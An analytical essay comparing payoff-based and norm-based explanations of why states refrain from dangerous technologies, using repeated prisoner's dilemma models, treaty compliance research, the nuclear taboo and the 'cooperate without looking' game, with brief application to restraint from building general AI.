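# Norms and taboos as sources of technology restraint, and whether one could hold against building general AI

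## Two explanations of why states hold back from a dangerous technology

States sometimes leave a useful but dangerous technology unused, or never build it. Scholars of international relations explain this restraint in two main ways. On the payoff-based account, each state compares the gains and losses from keeping an agreement with those from breaking it, and chooses whichever benefits it more. Constructivists, the rival school, argue that shared ideas shape what states want as well as how they pursue it, so a state can come to see an option as wrong and stop considering it at all. Both accounts fit much of the same history, but their predictions differ when the benefits of breaking the restraint increase.

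Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. No state has used one in war since 1945, though in the 1950s senior people in the US government expected them to become ordinary weapons. Lieutenant General James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, wrote in 1958 that they would become conventional because of their cost, effectiveness and ease of handling. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought this was inevitable for the smaller weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) relates these forecasts to an old belief in military thinking that any weapon comes to look legitimate once armies have it.

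Gavin's reasons were all benefits to the user. A payoff theorist would say that Gavin was right to reason from payoffs but left out how the other side would respond.

### Restraint as a calculation

The standard way to model how each state's payoff depends on the other's choice is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two states each choose whether to hold back from the technology or go ahead with it. If both hold back, each gets R, the reward for mutual restraint. If both go ahead, each gets P, the punishment. If only one goes ahead, it gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

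In a single round, neither state has a reason to hold back. Going ahead yields T instead of R if the other state holds back, and P instead of S if the other state goes ahead too. Repetition gives each state a reason to hold back, because a state that breaks the agreement today can lose its partner's restraint tomorrow. The importance of that loss depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. An interest rate of 5 percent corresponds to a δ of about 0.95. δ also includes the chance that there will be a next period, so a government that expects to fall within the year has a low δ.

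Suppose both states follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: hold back as long as the other side has always held back, and if it ever goes ahead, go ahead in every period from then on. A state that keeps the agreement gets R forever, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that breaks it gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back pays at least as well when

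R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from breaking the agreement. The bottom is the distance a state falls between its one good period and the breakdown that follows. With R = 3 and P = 1, the numbers come out like this:

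| Temptation T | T − R | T − P | δ needed for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 21 | 18 | 20 | 0.9 |

A state with a δ of 0.85 holds back at T = 5 and T = 11 but goes ahead at T = 21, even though neither its δ nor its partner's behavior has changed. Solving the same condition for T shows that a state holds back only up to T = (R − δP)/(1 − δ), which is 21 for a δ of 0.9 and 41 for a δ of 0.95. Every δ below 1 has such a limit, so restraint that rests on payoffs alone ends when T rises far enough.

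This calculation holds the other payoffs fixed, but in practice they may change too. If the advance that raises T to 21 also makes the outcome where everyone goes ahead much worse, so that P drops from 1 to −15, the δ needed for restraint falls from 0.9 back to 0.5. Nuclear arsenals plausibly worked this way. As they grew, a successful first strike could achieve more, but an exchange would also ruin both sides. A payoff theorist can therefore expect states to leave some very powerful technologies unused, even without moral objections.

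Detection also matters, because a "period" in the model is the time the other side needs to notice a breach and respond. If a state has a yearly δ of 0.95 and its rival would need five years to find out about a breach, the state's effective δ is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. That is high enough to keep the state from breaching at T = 5 but not at T = 11.

In laboratory experiments, people behave roughly as the condition implies, but meeting it does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, who played prisoner's dilemmas that were either one-shot or had a known chance of another round. Cooperation fell as the gain from defecting rose, and it grew with the chance of continuing. For one set of payoffs, where the condition requires a δ of only a third, they estimate that about 20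 percent of experienced players cooperate in the first round when the chance of another round is 0.105, 50 percent when it is 0.5, and 81 percent when it is 0.895. At 0.5, half the players defect in the first round even though mutual restraint is a stable outcome.

The likely reason is that a player who holds back also risks being the only one who does. S, the payoff for cooperating alone, does not appear in the condition, yet in the pooled data people cooperate less when they stand to lose more by cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that high rates of cooperation emerge only when cooperation is robust to doubt about what the other side will do. The strongest temptation in their data corresponds to a T of only about 8 on the table's scale, so any claim about how people behave at 11 or 21 is an extrapolation. These were also laboratory subjects, whereas a government has advisers,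 rivals and a parliament.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Real agreements are harder to analyze than a game with two players and endless punishment, because they have many parties, who can quit, forgive each other and renegotiate. The economist Scott Barrett has worked out how this affects the payoff-based account. He starts from the fact that no outside authority can compel a state to keep a treaty, so an agreement between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of these agreements and found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

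Threats to punish cheaters are hard to make credible, Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, because punishing a cheater usually hurts the punisher too. A bigger breach brings a bigger gain, so deterring it takes a stiffer penalty, which hurts the punisher more and makes the threat harder to believe. Grim trigger, which answers a breach with permanent punishment, has this weakness in an extreme form, because both sides know they would do better to resume cooperating. When three or more parties can renegotiate, there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation. The result, which Barrett calls depressing, is that cooperation is often hardest to get where it would do the most good, because those cases need the stiffest penalties.

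States can also withdraw from a treaty with proper notice, after which they no longer have to comply, so Barrett treats keeping countries in the treaty as harder than getting members to comply. A treaty that can deter a country from staying out can also deter smaller breaches without extra measures.

Barrett's main example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which threatens countries outside it with trade restrictions. Members had their own reason to carry out the threat, because production would otherwise have moved to non-members. When Russia looked likely to miss its obligations, a hint from the other parties that they might restrict its trade was enough. Barrett doubts that trade restrictions would work for greenhouse gases, because making almost any product emits some of them and the sanctions would have to cover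 nearly all trade. With weapons and other dangerous technologies, too, a penalty deters if the states that must impose it would be willing to do so when the time came.

Yet states mostly keep their treaties, with very little enforcement. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars took this record as evidence that compliance depends largely on good management, which means clearing up ambiguities and helping states that lack the means to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that because states choose their treaties, a high rate of compliance may show only that a treaty required little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that still pays for rehearsals, and concludes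 that the cuts were harmless. She doesn't notice that her orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

They define a treaty's depth as how far its requirements depart from what states would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. With initial tariffs of 100 percent and a discount factor of 0.95, a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. But even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

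The history of arms control supports them fairly well. SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979, limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. It limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ships displaced nearly 36,000. Japan cheated systematically and often in secret. Even the Montreal Protocol looks shallower on this reading, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. Downs and colleagues quote Barrett's own 1994 paper as saying that the protocol may not have improved much on what countries would have done alone. That fits poorly with Barrett's later use of the protocol as the model of a treaty with effective enforcement.

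The START treaty is harder for them to explain. It cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent and had almost no enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so comparing the cuts with earlier Soviet plans overstates the treaty's depth. This may well be right, but the argument then depends heavily on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty.

Their best case of a treaty that went from failure to success concerns oil tankers. For more than two decades, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. From 1978 the rules instead required a particular kind of ballast tank. Almost every tanker complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that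 lacked the certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

A long record of nobody building or using a technology is weak evidence of restraint unless somebody had a good reason to do so. For example, a ban on a weapon that no army wants will go unbroken.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They set ideas aside because policymakers know so little about how to change preferences on purpose, whereas constructivists start with ideas.

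### Restraint as a rule

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two logics by which people and states act. Under the logic of consequences, an actor estimates what each of its alternatives would bring about and picks the one that best serves its preferences. Under the logic of appropriateness, an actor works out what sort of situation it is in and what an actor of its kind ought to do there, and then does that. Olsen and March (2004), in *The logic of appropriateness*, add that people follow rules of appropriateness because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate.

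An officer whose troops capture an enemy field hospital gains doctors and medical supplies, which are valuable in war. An officer who follows the logic of consequences weighs their use against the risk of reprisals. One who follows the logic of appropriateness leaves the medical staff alone because that is how a professional soldier treats them, without considering what they would be worth. In the middle of the nineteenth century, commanders regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who had seen the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his fellow founders of the Red Cross had to persuade them to give up this view.

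Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, use that campaign as one of the cases in their general account of how such rules arise. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. A few committed people first persuade some states to adopt the norm. Once enough states have done so, others follow, partly under pressure and partly because they want to look legitimate. Women's suffrage spread this way. Twenty states adopted it in the eight decades up to 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries where nobody at home was pressing for it.

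Internalization is the last stage of the process, when actors stop calculating whether the norm benefits them and rarely debate it. Few people today discuss whether slavery is useful, and a government that refrains from it is not resisting temptation in any ordinary sense. Constructivists think something similar can happen with weapons, and Tannenwald argues that such a taboo developed around the use of nuclear weapons, much of the time against the wishes of the United States.

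March and Olsen say that any given action probably has elements of both logics, and neither they nor the other pair of scholars divides states into calculators and rule-followers. March and Olsen describe several ways the two logics might fit together. One is developmental. States enter an arrangement because it benefits them, build up rules and identities as they gain experience with it, and pass these on to successors who never made the original calculation. If that is right, restraint that began as a bargain can become more durable over time.

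They also suggest that actors tend to follow whichever logic is clearer. Actors calculate when the payoffs are precise and the rule is vague, but follow the rule when it is clear and the payoffs are uncertain. If so, a temptation that grew large and obvious would threaten even a norm that states sincerely hold.

Finnemore and Sikkink go further and object to treating norms and rationality as opposites, because people who promote norms plan their campaigns shrewdly, and what counts as a sensible choice depends on the norms around it. The objection is fair, and it narrows the dispute between the two accounts. Both allow for intelligent, purposeful states, but they disagree about whether those states consider the benefit of breaking the restraint when they decide.

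### What each account predicts when the payoffs shift

If the payoff-based account is right, restraint should hold as T rises to the ceiling and fail soon after T passes it, first in the states that have the most to gain or that discount the future most. Records of private deliberation should show officials weighing gains and losses. Restraint should also strengthen when detection gets faster or penalties get harsher. Downs and colleagues interpreted the spread of nuclear weapons this way in 1996, writing that the nonproliferation regime was fraying because the relative cost of the weapons had fallen.

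If states have internalized the restraint, it should last even when breaking it would benefit them. We should expect leaders to ignore the option or dismiss it without weighing the gains and losses. We should also expect a state that breaks the rule, or wants an exception, to feel the need to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the United States' justification for keeping land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to give if it had recognized no norm against them. Internalized restraint can also fail when incentives haven't changed. This would usually happen through contestation, an open dispute over whether the norm is valid or applies to the case at hand.

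A norm may also work in a way that falls between these and is easily mistaken for internalization, by lowering the payoff from breaking an agreement. Suppose that shame at home and condemnation abroad reduce that payoff, T, by 6. A state that faces a T of 11 then acts as though it were 5, and a δ of 0.5 is enough to keep it in the agreement. If T rises to 21, the state acts as though it were 15, and the δ it needs rises to about 0.86. The norm delays a violation, perhaps for a long time, but a large enough T can still outweigh it. So evidence that leaders dislike the thought of breaking a rule does not show whether they would keep it when the prize is large enough. For the rule to hold regardless of the prize, leaders have to leave T out of the decision, and some game theorists have modelled why an actor might gain by refusing to look at it.

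The two explanations are hard to tell apart because each can be adjusted to fit almost any result. If a state shows surprising restraint, a payoff theorist can say that breaking it would have hurt the state's reputation in a way nobody had noticed before. If a state violates a norm, a constructivist can say that it had never really internalized the norm. March and Olsen describe the same problem in theoretical terms. Committed consequentialists regard rules as ways to save effort, while their opponents regard calculation as just one more rule that certain actors follow. The useful evidence comes from cases where the benefit of breaking the restraint was plainly large, or rose while the restraint was in force, and where some record survives of how the decision was made.

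General AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at it. Whoever built such a system first could gain a large economic and military advantage, but a system that its makers could not control might harm everyone, including the states that had held back. In the model's terms, T is large and probably rising, and nobody knows how low P is.

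## What separates a taboo from a convention, a rule and a habit

Scholars who study restraint use the word "taboo" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it often means only that hardly anyone does something. They do so because habits, conventions, norms and legal rules can all keep people from doing something without making it taboo.

Someone who eats porridge every morning because they ate it the day before has a habit. They would keep it if everyone else switched to toast, and nobody would object if they stopped. A family that eats dinner at seven follows a convention. Each member turns up at seven because the others will be there, and would turn up at eight if the others did. If the family also thinks it rude to start before everyone has food, waiting is a norm, and the others disapprove of anyone who starts early. A handbook chapter, *Norms in Law and Economics*, makes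 the same distinction. Expectations alone sustain a convention, without anyone needing a moral view of it, whereas a norm depends partly on people's attitudes.

A restaurant that sells spoiled meat breaks a legal rule, and an inspector can close it. Elster (1989) points out in *Social Norms and Economic Theory* that legal rules differ from social norms in who enforces them. Specialists enforce the law because they would lose their jobs if they didn't, while ordinary members of the community enforce social norms, and not always out of self-interest. Treaties are formally law, but nobody can compel the states that sign them to comply, so in practice their enforcement looks a good deal like the disapproval that enforces social norms.

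Eating human flesh is taboo. Most people have never considered eating it, would not want to hear about its nutritional value, and would think less of a dinner guest who brought the subject up. They would still refuse to eat it if it were legal.

Tannenwald describes how a convention can become a norm. States leave a weapon unused for whatever reason, such as fear of retaliation, a shortage of bombs or chance. Non-use then becomes the convention, and the convention eventually creates an obligation, much as custom does in international law.

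### The two elements of a taboo

Tannenwald describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that protects people from behavior they regard as dangerous. A taboo consists of people's beliefs about the behavior, so a long record of non-use does not by itself show that one exists.

Tannenwald distinguishes a taboo's objective element from its intersubjective one, which lies in the beliefs people share. Objectively, a taboo prohibits something, refers to a danger, and carries the expectation of awful or unpredictable consequences for breaking it. The nuclear taboo also has a bright line. Anyone can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and Tannenwald thinks the first use would put everyone in a new world at once. In other ways the nuclear case falls short of a full taboo. When Tannenwald wrote in 2005, no treaty explicitly outlawed the use of nuclear weapons, and the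 nuclear states openly owned them and prepared to use them, which a full taboo would also forbid.

The intersubjective element is people's belief that the prohibition is a taboo. Political and military leaders began using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use to describe. Tannenwald argues that the belief could still affect their choices, because people act on the situation as they see it.

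Treating leaders' use of the word "taboo" as proof that one exists comes close to making the taboo true by definition, and their use of the word is fairly weak evidence. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, concedes that the early inhibition against using nuclear weapons lacked the absolute, unthinking quality that the word implies. Some officials who spoke of a taboo wanted to get rid of it. Their complaints are good evidence that other people held a norm, since the officials felt held back by an attitude they did not share. Evidence of a taboo in the full sense would have to show that leaders had stopped considering the use of nuclear weapons.

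### What norms do besides forbid

Norms have what Tannenwald calls regulative effects when they constrain something people could already do, as a rule against talking during a chess game does. They have constitutive effects when they create categories, roles or identities, as the rules for moving the pieces create the game of chess. The nuclear taboo's main regulative effect is the prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. Its constitutive effects include the category of "weapons of mass destruction", which a United Nations commission defined in 1948, and the idea that a civilized state does not use such weapons.

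When people class some weapons as unacceptable, they pay less attention to the harm that other weapons do. This by-product is called a permissive effect. In the 1991 Gulf War, for instance, the coalition against Iraq did not use nuclear weapons but dropped fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon.

A payoff theorist can account for regulative effects by subtracting a penalty from the temptation payoff T. Constitutive effects are harder to include because they change what a government wants and which options it has. For example, a government might build up its conventional forces because it already regards nuclear weapons as unacceptable. If it later leaves its nuclear weapons unused because those forces are good enough to win, the decision looks prudent, but the norm helped produce the payoffs that seem to explain it. Tannenwald therefore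 objects to treating the taboo as whatever material factors leave unexplained.

### Schelling's focal point

The economist Thomas Schelling offered an explanation that relies much less on morality. His work on bargaining introduced the idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on without talking because it stands out to all of them. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city and have no phones may both head for the main station, though many other places would do as well. Similarly, enemies at war can seldom negotiate limits, so a limit has to be one that each side expects the other to recognize. "No nuclear weapons" can work as a limit, but "no nuclear weapons above two kilotons" probably can't, because nobody could say why it should be two and not three.

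Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), called it simply an established convention that nuclear weapons are different. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons smaller than the largest conventional explosives, but the convention covered these too. One argument for treating all nuclear weapons alike was that escalation would have no natural stopping place once armies had used any of them, and people sometimes compared the first small bomb to "one little drink" for a recovering alcoholic.

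Schelling finds the same all-or-none quality in other limits in war. During the Korean War the United States never bombed air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria kept to this understanding by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their American targets. This makes sense as a way of observing a limit that both sides could recognize, though it would be absurd as a moral gesture.

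Tannenwald replies that focal points are not natural, because what stands out depends on the culture, the politics and the people involved. People had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of strategic bombing. Poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but not in the Second, was a competing precedent, and for some years people could have come to see the bomb either way. Campaigners, non-nuclear states and the United Nations worked to have it treated more like gas, and the line was challenged again whenever engineers developed smaller nuclear weapons.

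I̶n̶ f̶a̶c̶t̶ Schelling would have had little trouble accepting most of this.

The lecture itself attributes much of the uniqueness of nuclear weapons to people's perception of them as unique, and considers which policies might preserve or weaken that perception. Tannenwald's reply is persuasive about where the line between nuclear and other weapons came from, but that line can still work as a focal point even if people had to establish it.

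The difference between a convention and a taboo matters when a state could use a nuclear weapon without leading to further use. Suppose a government was sure it could use one small bomb against an enemy that had none, and then stop. If the line were only a convention, the government would lose much of its reason to hold back, but if it held the taboo, it would still refuse. Schelling reports both attitudes among people who insisted that a small nuclear weapon was not an ordinary one. Some argued from bright lines and slippery slopes, while others felt that anyone who had to ask why would not understand the answer, which is much closer to a taboo.

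### How a norm spreads and sinks in

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, cascades and is finally internalized, and people have different motives for supporting it at each stage. Norm entrepreneurs, their term for campaigners such as the founders of the Red Cross, promote the norm in the first stage. These campaigners have to compete with existing norms and sometimes have to violate them, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes. Most also need an organization to work from and the support of some governments.

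The cascade starts at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and by December 124 had joined the treaty. Which states adopt the norm also matters. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came out for the ban in mid-1997, while the United States refused to join and failed to stop the cascade. States that follow at this stage want to look legitimate, and they may also want to fit in with their peers or think well of themselves.

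The one-third figure is only a rough guide. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to tell in advance when one will. Their two main examples, suffrage and land mines, both succeeded, so they are little help in estimating how often a norm reaches a third of states and then stalls. Many norms never tip. Temperance, for example, failed to reach a critical mass, although many of its campaigners also worked against slavery and for women's suffrage.

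Once a norm spreads, people can internalize it through repetition and through professional training, which teaches them what to value as well as how to do the job. But states can obey the same norm for different reasons, and the reason affects how long they keep obeying it.

| Why an actor obeys | What would end it | What private discussions would contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear | The penalty shrinks, or T outgrows it | Retaliation and sanctions |
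| Reputation | Nobody is watching, or the audience stops caring | Allies, voters and world opinion |
| Conviction | Someone persuades the actor that the act is right, at least this once | The option, and someone rejecting it as wrong |
| Without thought | Someone raises the option and others take it seriously | Nothing about the option |

Tannenwald says that a taboo works instrumentally when leaders follow it to avoid the consequences of breaking it, such as a damaged reputation, and substantively when they think the act itself is wrong. It may go further and become an assumption that nobody voices. Some states may believe that using nuclear weapons is wrong, while others follow the taboo only in deference to the states that believe this.

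Obedience without thought should hold up well as T rises, because nobody is tracking T. But it is not necessarily the most secure kind, because leaders who have never had to defend a rule may have no answer when somebody makes a good case for an exception.

### Values that people refuse to trade

The psychologists Baron and Spranca studied a similar refusal in individuals. Their paper *Protected Values* (1997) examined absolute values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. They proposed that such values express rules about actions, regardless of the consequences. In economic terms, no amount of another good can make up for the loss of the protected one. If a state treated restraint this way, the ceiling on T in the repeated game would disappear, because no benefit would be large enough to make the state abandon its restraint.

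Someone with a protected value tends to be insensitive to quantity. People with a protected value for forests often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would change nothing. *Protected values and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1999) found that people with protected values object more strongly to harmful acts than to harmful omissions, so they may refuse to destroy one forest to save several. It found only a weak link between protected values and indifference to the number of acts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, quoted by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, define the related idea of a sacred value more strictly, as one that a community treats as so important that it forbids even comparing it with ordinary values.

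People may say they hold a value absolutely but be willing to compromise it in practice. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read a list of 13 acts to 50 students and asked whether each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. On average the students said "never" 57 percent of the time, ranging from 28 percent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 percent for a company dumping trash in a river. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would justify the acts they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of those acts, but changed only about 10 percent of their "never" answers. In later experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the harm was small or improbable.

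Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge. The interviews support this only modestly, since the students kept nine in ten of their answers. But they lost nothing by standing firm in a 20-minute interview that paid $3. A government with a rival at its borders would have a much stronger motive to look for exceptions.

### Telling a taboo from prudence

A government that avoids using a weapon out of prudence will often behave like one that holds a taboo against it. Either may also sign treaties and invest in alternatives. Tannenwald accepts that either motive could explain why the United States came to rely less on nuclear weapons from the 1960s. To tell the motives apart, she searches the records of decisions for "taboo talk", meaning references to a taboo or statements that an act is simply wrong. She also asks who bore the burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the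 few officials who doubted that the United States should use the bomb, but it later shifted to anyone who wanted to use one.

Talk is limited evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink note that fully internalized norms are hard to detect because nobody discusses them, so a norm that leaders have only half accepted may be discussed most. Official statements can also hide restraint. Through the 1960s the Soviet Union denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Yet Schelling points out that it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in a war bound to go nuclear. Three further tests are based on what states did and did not do.

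One test for a taboo is whether a state held back when it would have gained by breaking the rule. The clearest cases involve an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. Even then, the state may have feared consequences that are easy to miss in hindsight, such as angering its allies or setting a precedent for its rivals, and what matters is what its leaders believed they would gain at the time. The test can also miss a real taboo. If the taboo has already led a state to build good alternatives, breaking the rule will seem to offer little, and the state's restraint will look like simple self-interest.

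Another test is whether people ever considered the option at all. Schelling recalls a proposal from the 1970s to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. American arms controllers and energy analysts all dismissed it without argument, as though the objections were too obvious to state.

Silence about an option, however, is weak evidence of a taboo if the option was useless. Suppose leaders who hold a taboo leave the option out of their discussions nine times in ten. If the weapon would not have helped, leaders guided only by prudence might leave it out eight times in ten, so silence barely raises the odds of a taboo. If the weapon would plainly have helped, the same leaders might leave it out only one time in ten, so silence multiplies the odds by nine. This test therefore works best in cases that pass the first one. Gaps in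 the record can still mislead, because officials who fear a leak may keep an option off paper. The test can also miss real conviction, because leaders who raise the option and reject it as wrong fail it.

The last test is how violators behave. A state that denies or hides what it did, when it could have defended it, evidently expects condemnation. This behavior is better evidence of its audience's views than of its own. Secrecy may also serve to keep an enemy off guard or to avoid sanctions. An open defense does not always count against the norm, because a state that asks for an exception, as the United States did for its land mines in Korea, acknowledges that there is a rule. A violator weakens a norm more by insisting that the weapon is ordinary and that its use needs no excuse.

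## Models in which refusing to weigh the benefits is worth it

Game theory mostly studies actors who compare payoffs, but it can also describe actors who have internalized a rule and do not compare them. Several economists and biologists have modelled actors who do better because they refuse to find out what they would gain by breaking a rule. This kind of restraint also has a limit, but it differs from the limit that a calculating state faces.

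### A price on breaking the rule

The simplest way to add a norm to the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to charge a state for breaking it. Call the charge k. According to *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, what enforces norms is internalized values, disapproval, refusal to deal with the offender and sometimes private violence. For a state, k might include its leaders' guilt, condemnation abroad and allies who stop sharing intelligence. The state gets T − k instead of T in the period of the breach, so the condition for restraint becomes

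δ ≥ (T − k − R)/(T − k − P).

In the earlier example, shame and condemnation reduced the temptation by 6, so k = 6. That reduction made a clear difference at T = 11 but little at T = 21. At T = 101, it lowers the δ needed only from 0.980 to 0.979.

How long the penalty lasts matters a great deal. A state with a δ of 0.9 can resist a T of up to 21 without any norm. A one-time penalty of 6 for a breach raises that ceiling to 27. If other states never forgive the breach, so that the penalty of 6 recurs in every period from then on, the ceiling rises by 60, to 81. A mild but permanent loss of standing can therefore deter more than a severe but brief scandal. However, T can still exceed the ceiling. Making k grow with the size of the breach raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it, unless k grows as fast as T.

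A protected value, held absolutely, amounts to an infinite k. But setting k to infinity doesn't explain why anyone would hold such a value or show whether they would keep it as the sacrifice grew. Researchers can also try to measure the aversion. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, built a model of choice that allows for people's dislike of trading lives against money, and tested it on health decisions. Measuring the aversion in governments would be much harder, because they face few such choices and seldom face the same one twice.

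With a finite k, moreover, the state is still calculating, which a government that had internalized the rule would not do.

### The envelope game

We tend to trust people more when they help without first asking what it will require of them. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses a two-player game to explain this. Each round goes as follows.

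1. Chance determines how much player 1 would gain by defecting and puts the figure in an envelope. The figure is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects. Only a player who has opened the envelope can let the choice depend on what is in it.
4. Player 2, who has watched both decisions, either ends the relationship or continues it. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability w.

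Cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of a and player 2 a payoff of b, both positive. Defection gives player 1 more than a, with a payoff of c_l when the temptation is low and c_h when it is high. It gives player 2 a negative payoff, d. Hoffman and colleagues assume that d is negative enough to make pb + (1 − p)d less than zero, so player 2 would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

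Suppose player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 opens an envelope or defects. A player 1 who never looks and always cooperates then earns a in every round, which is worth a/(1 − w) in total. The alternative is to cash in. Since opening the envelope ends the relationship anyway, a player who is going to open it may as well defect whatever it contains, and on average that yields p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h. So cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

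a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h.

Now suppose that player 2 tolerates looking and leaves only after a defection. Player 1 can open every envelope and will sometimes find the high figure inside. To cooperate even then, player 1 has to value the relationship more than the largest temptation:

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h.

In the first condition, the relationship must be worth more to Player 1 than the average temptation, and in the second it must be worth more than the largest one. If a = 1 and w = 0.9, the relationship is worth 10. If the temptation is 2 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest, it averages 5.6. A player who doesn't look will cooperate, because 10 is more than 5.6, but one who looks will defect when the temptation is 20.

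| Case | Value of the relationship | Average temptation | Peak temptation | Cooperation without looking | Cooperation after looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild peaks (c_h = 8) | 10 | 3.2 | 8 | Holds | Holds |
| Numbers above (c_h = 20) | 10 | 5.6 | 20 | Holds | Fails |
| Higher peaks (c_h = 60) | 10 | 13.6 | 60 | Fails | Fails |
| More frequent peaks (p = 0.55) | 10 | 10.1 | 20 | Fails | Fails |
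| Shorter relationship (w = 0.8) | 5 | 5.6 | 20 | Fails | Fails |

Refusing to look therefore raises the limit on the temptation player 1 can withstand, from 10 to 42 with these numbers, but does not remove it. The limit is much higher when large temptations are rare. A temptation of 200 that comes up once in a hundred rounds brings the average to only about 4, and a player who doesn't look would pass it up without noticing.

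A lasting rise in temptation is different, because player 1 knows the odds without opening the envelope. A government that had never studied a weapon could still learn from a rival's test or published research that the weapon had become more useful. Applying the game to love, Hoffman and colleagues expect people to stay in love through a single tempting offer, but to fall out of love after a permanent change in their prospects, such as unexpected success. General AI may become more useful every year, which would make it a case of permanent change.

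Player 1 would prefer to look if player 2 allowed it. A player who opened every envelope, cooperated at 2 and defected at 20 would expect to earn about 17 before the relationship ended, compared with 10 for never looking. Player 2 therefore has to deter looking, and will want to only if the occasional defection does enough damage. If b is 1 and d is −6, player 2 loses an average of 0.4 a round with an opportunistic partner and does better to leave. If d were only −3, player 2 would gain an average of 0.2 a round even with an opportunist and would have no reason to object to looking.

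*Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) derives both limits of this range for a single-round version. If high temptations are too common, a player who doesn't look would rather defect than cooperate. If they are too rare, player 2 accepts occasional defections and lets player 1 look. With the numbers above and d = −6, not looking makes sense when p is between about 0.56 and 0.86. The range widens as defection does more harm. It is wider still if defection would hurt player 2 most when player 1 is most tempted. This seems a fair description of a war in which one side is considering using a terrible weapon.

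So the game's assumption about harm fits catastrophic technologies quite well. For example, a temptation of 200 that arises one time in a hundred would worry player 2 only if a defection harmed them more than 99 times as much as a round of cooperation benefits them. That ratio would be absurd between colleagues, but not between nuclear powers.

### Looking in secret

All this depends on player 2 being able to tell whether player 1 looked. Hoffman and colleagues assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They defend the assumption for individuals, who reveal that they looked by hesitating, blushing or asking questions.

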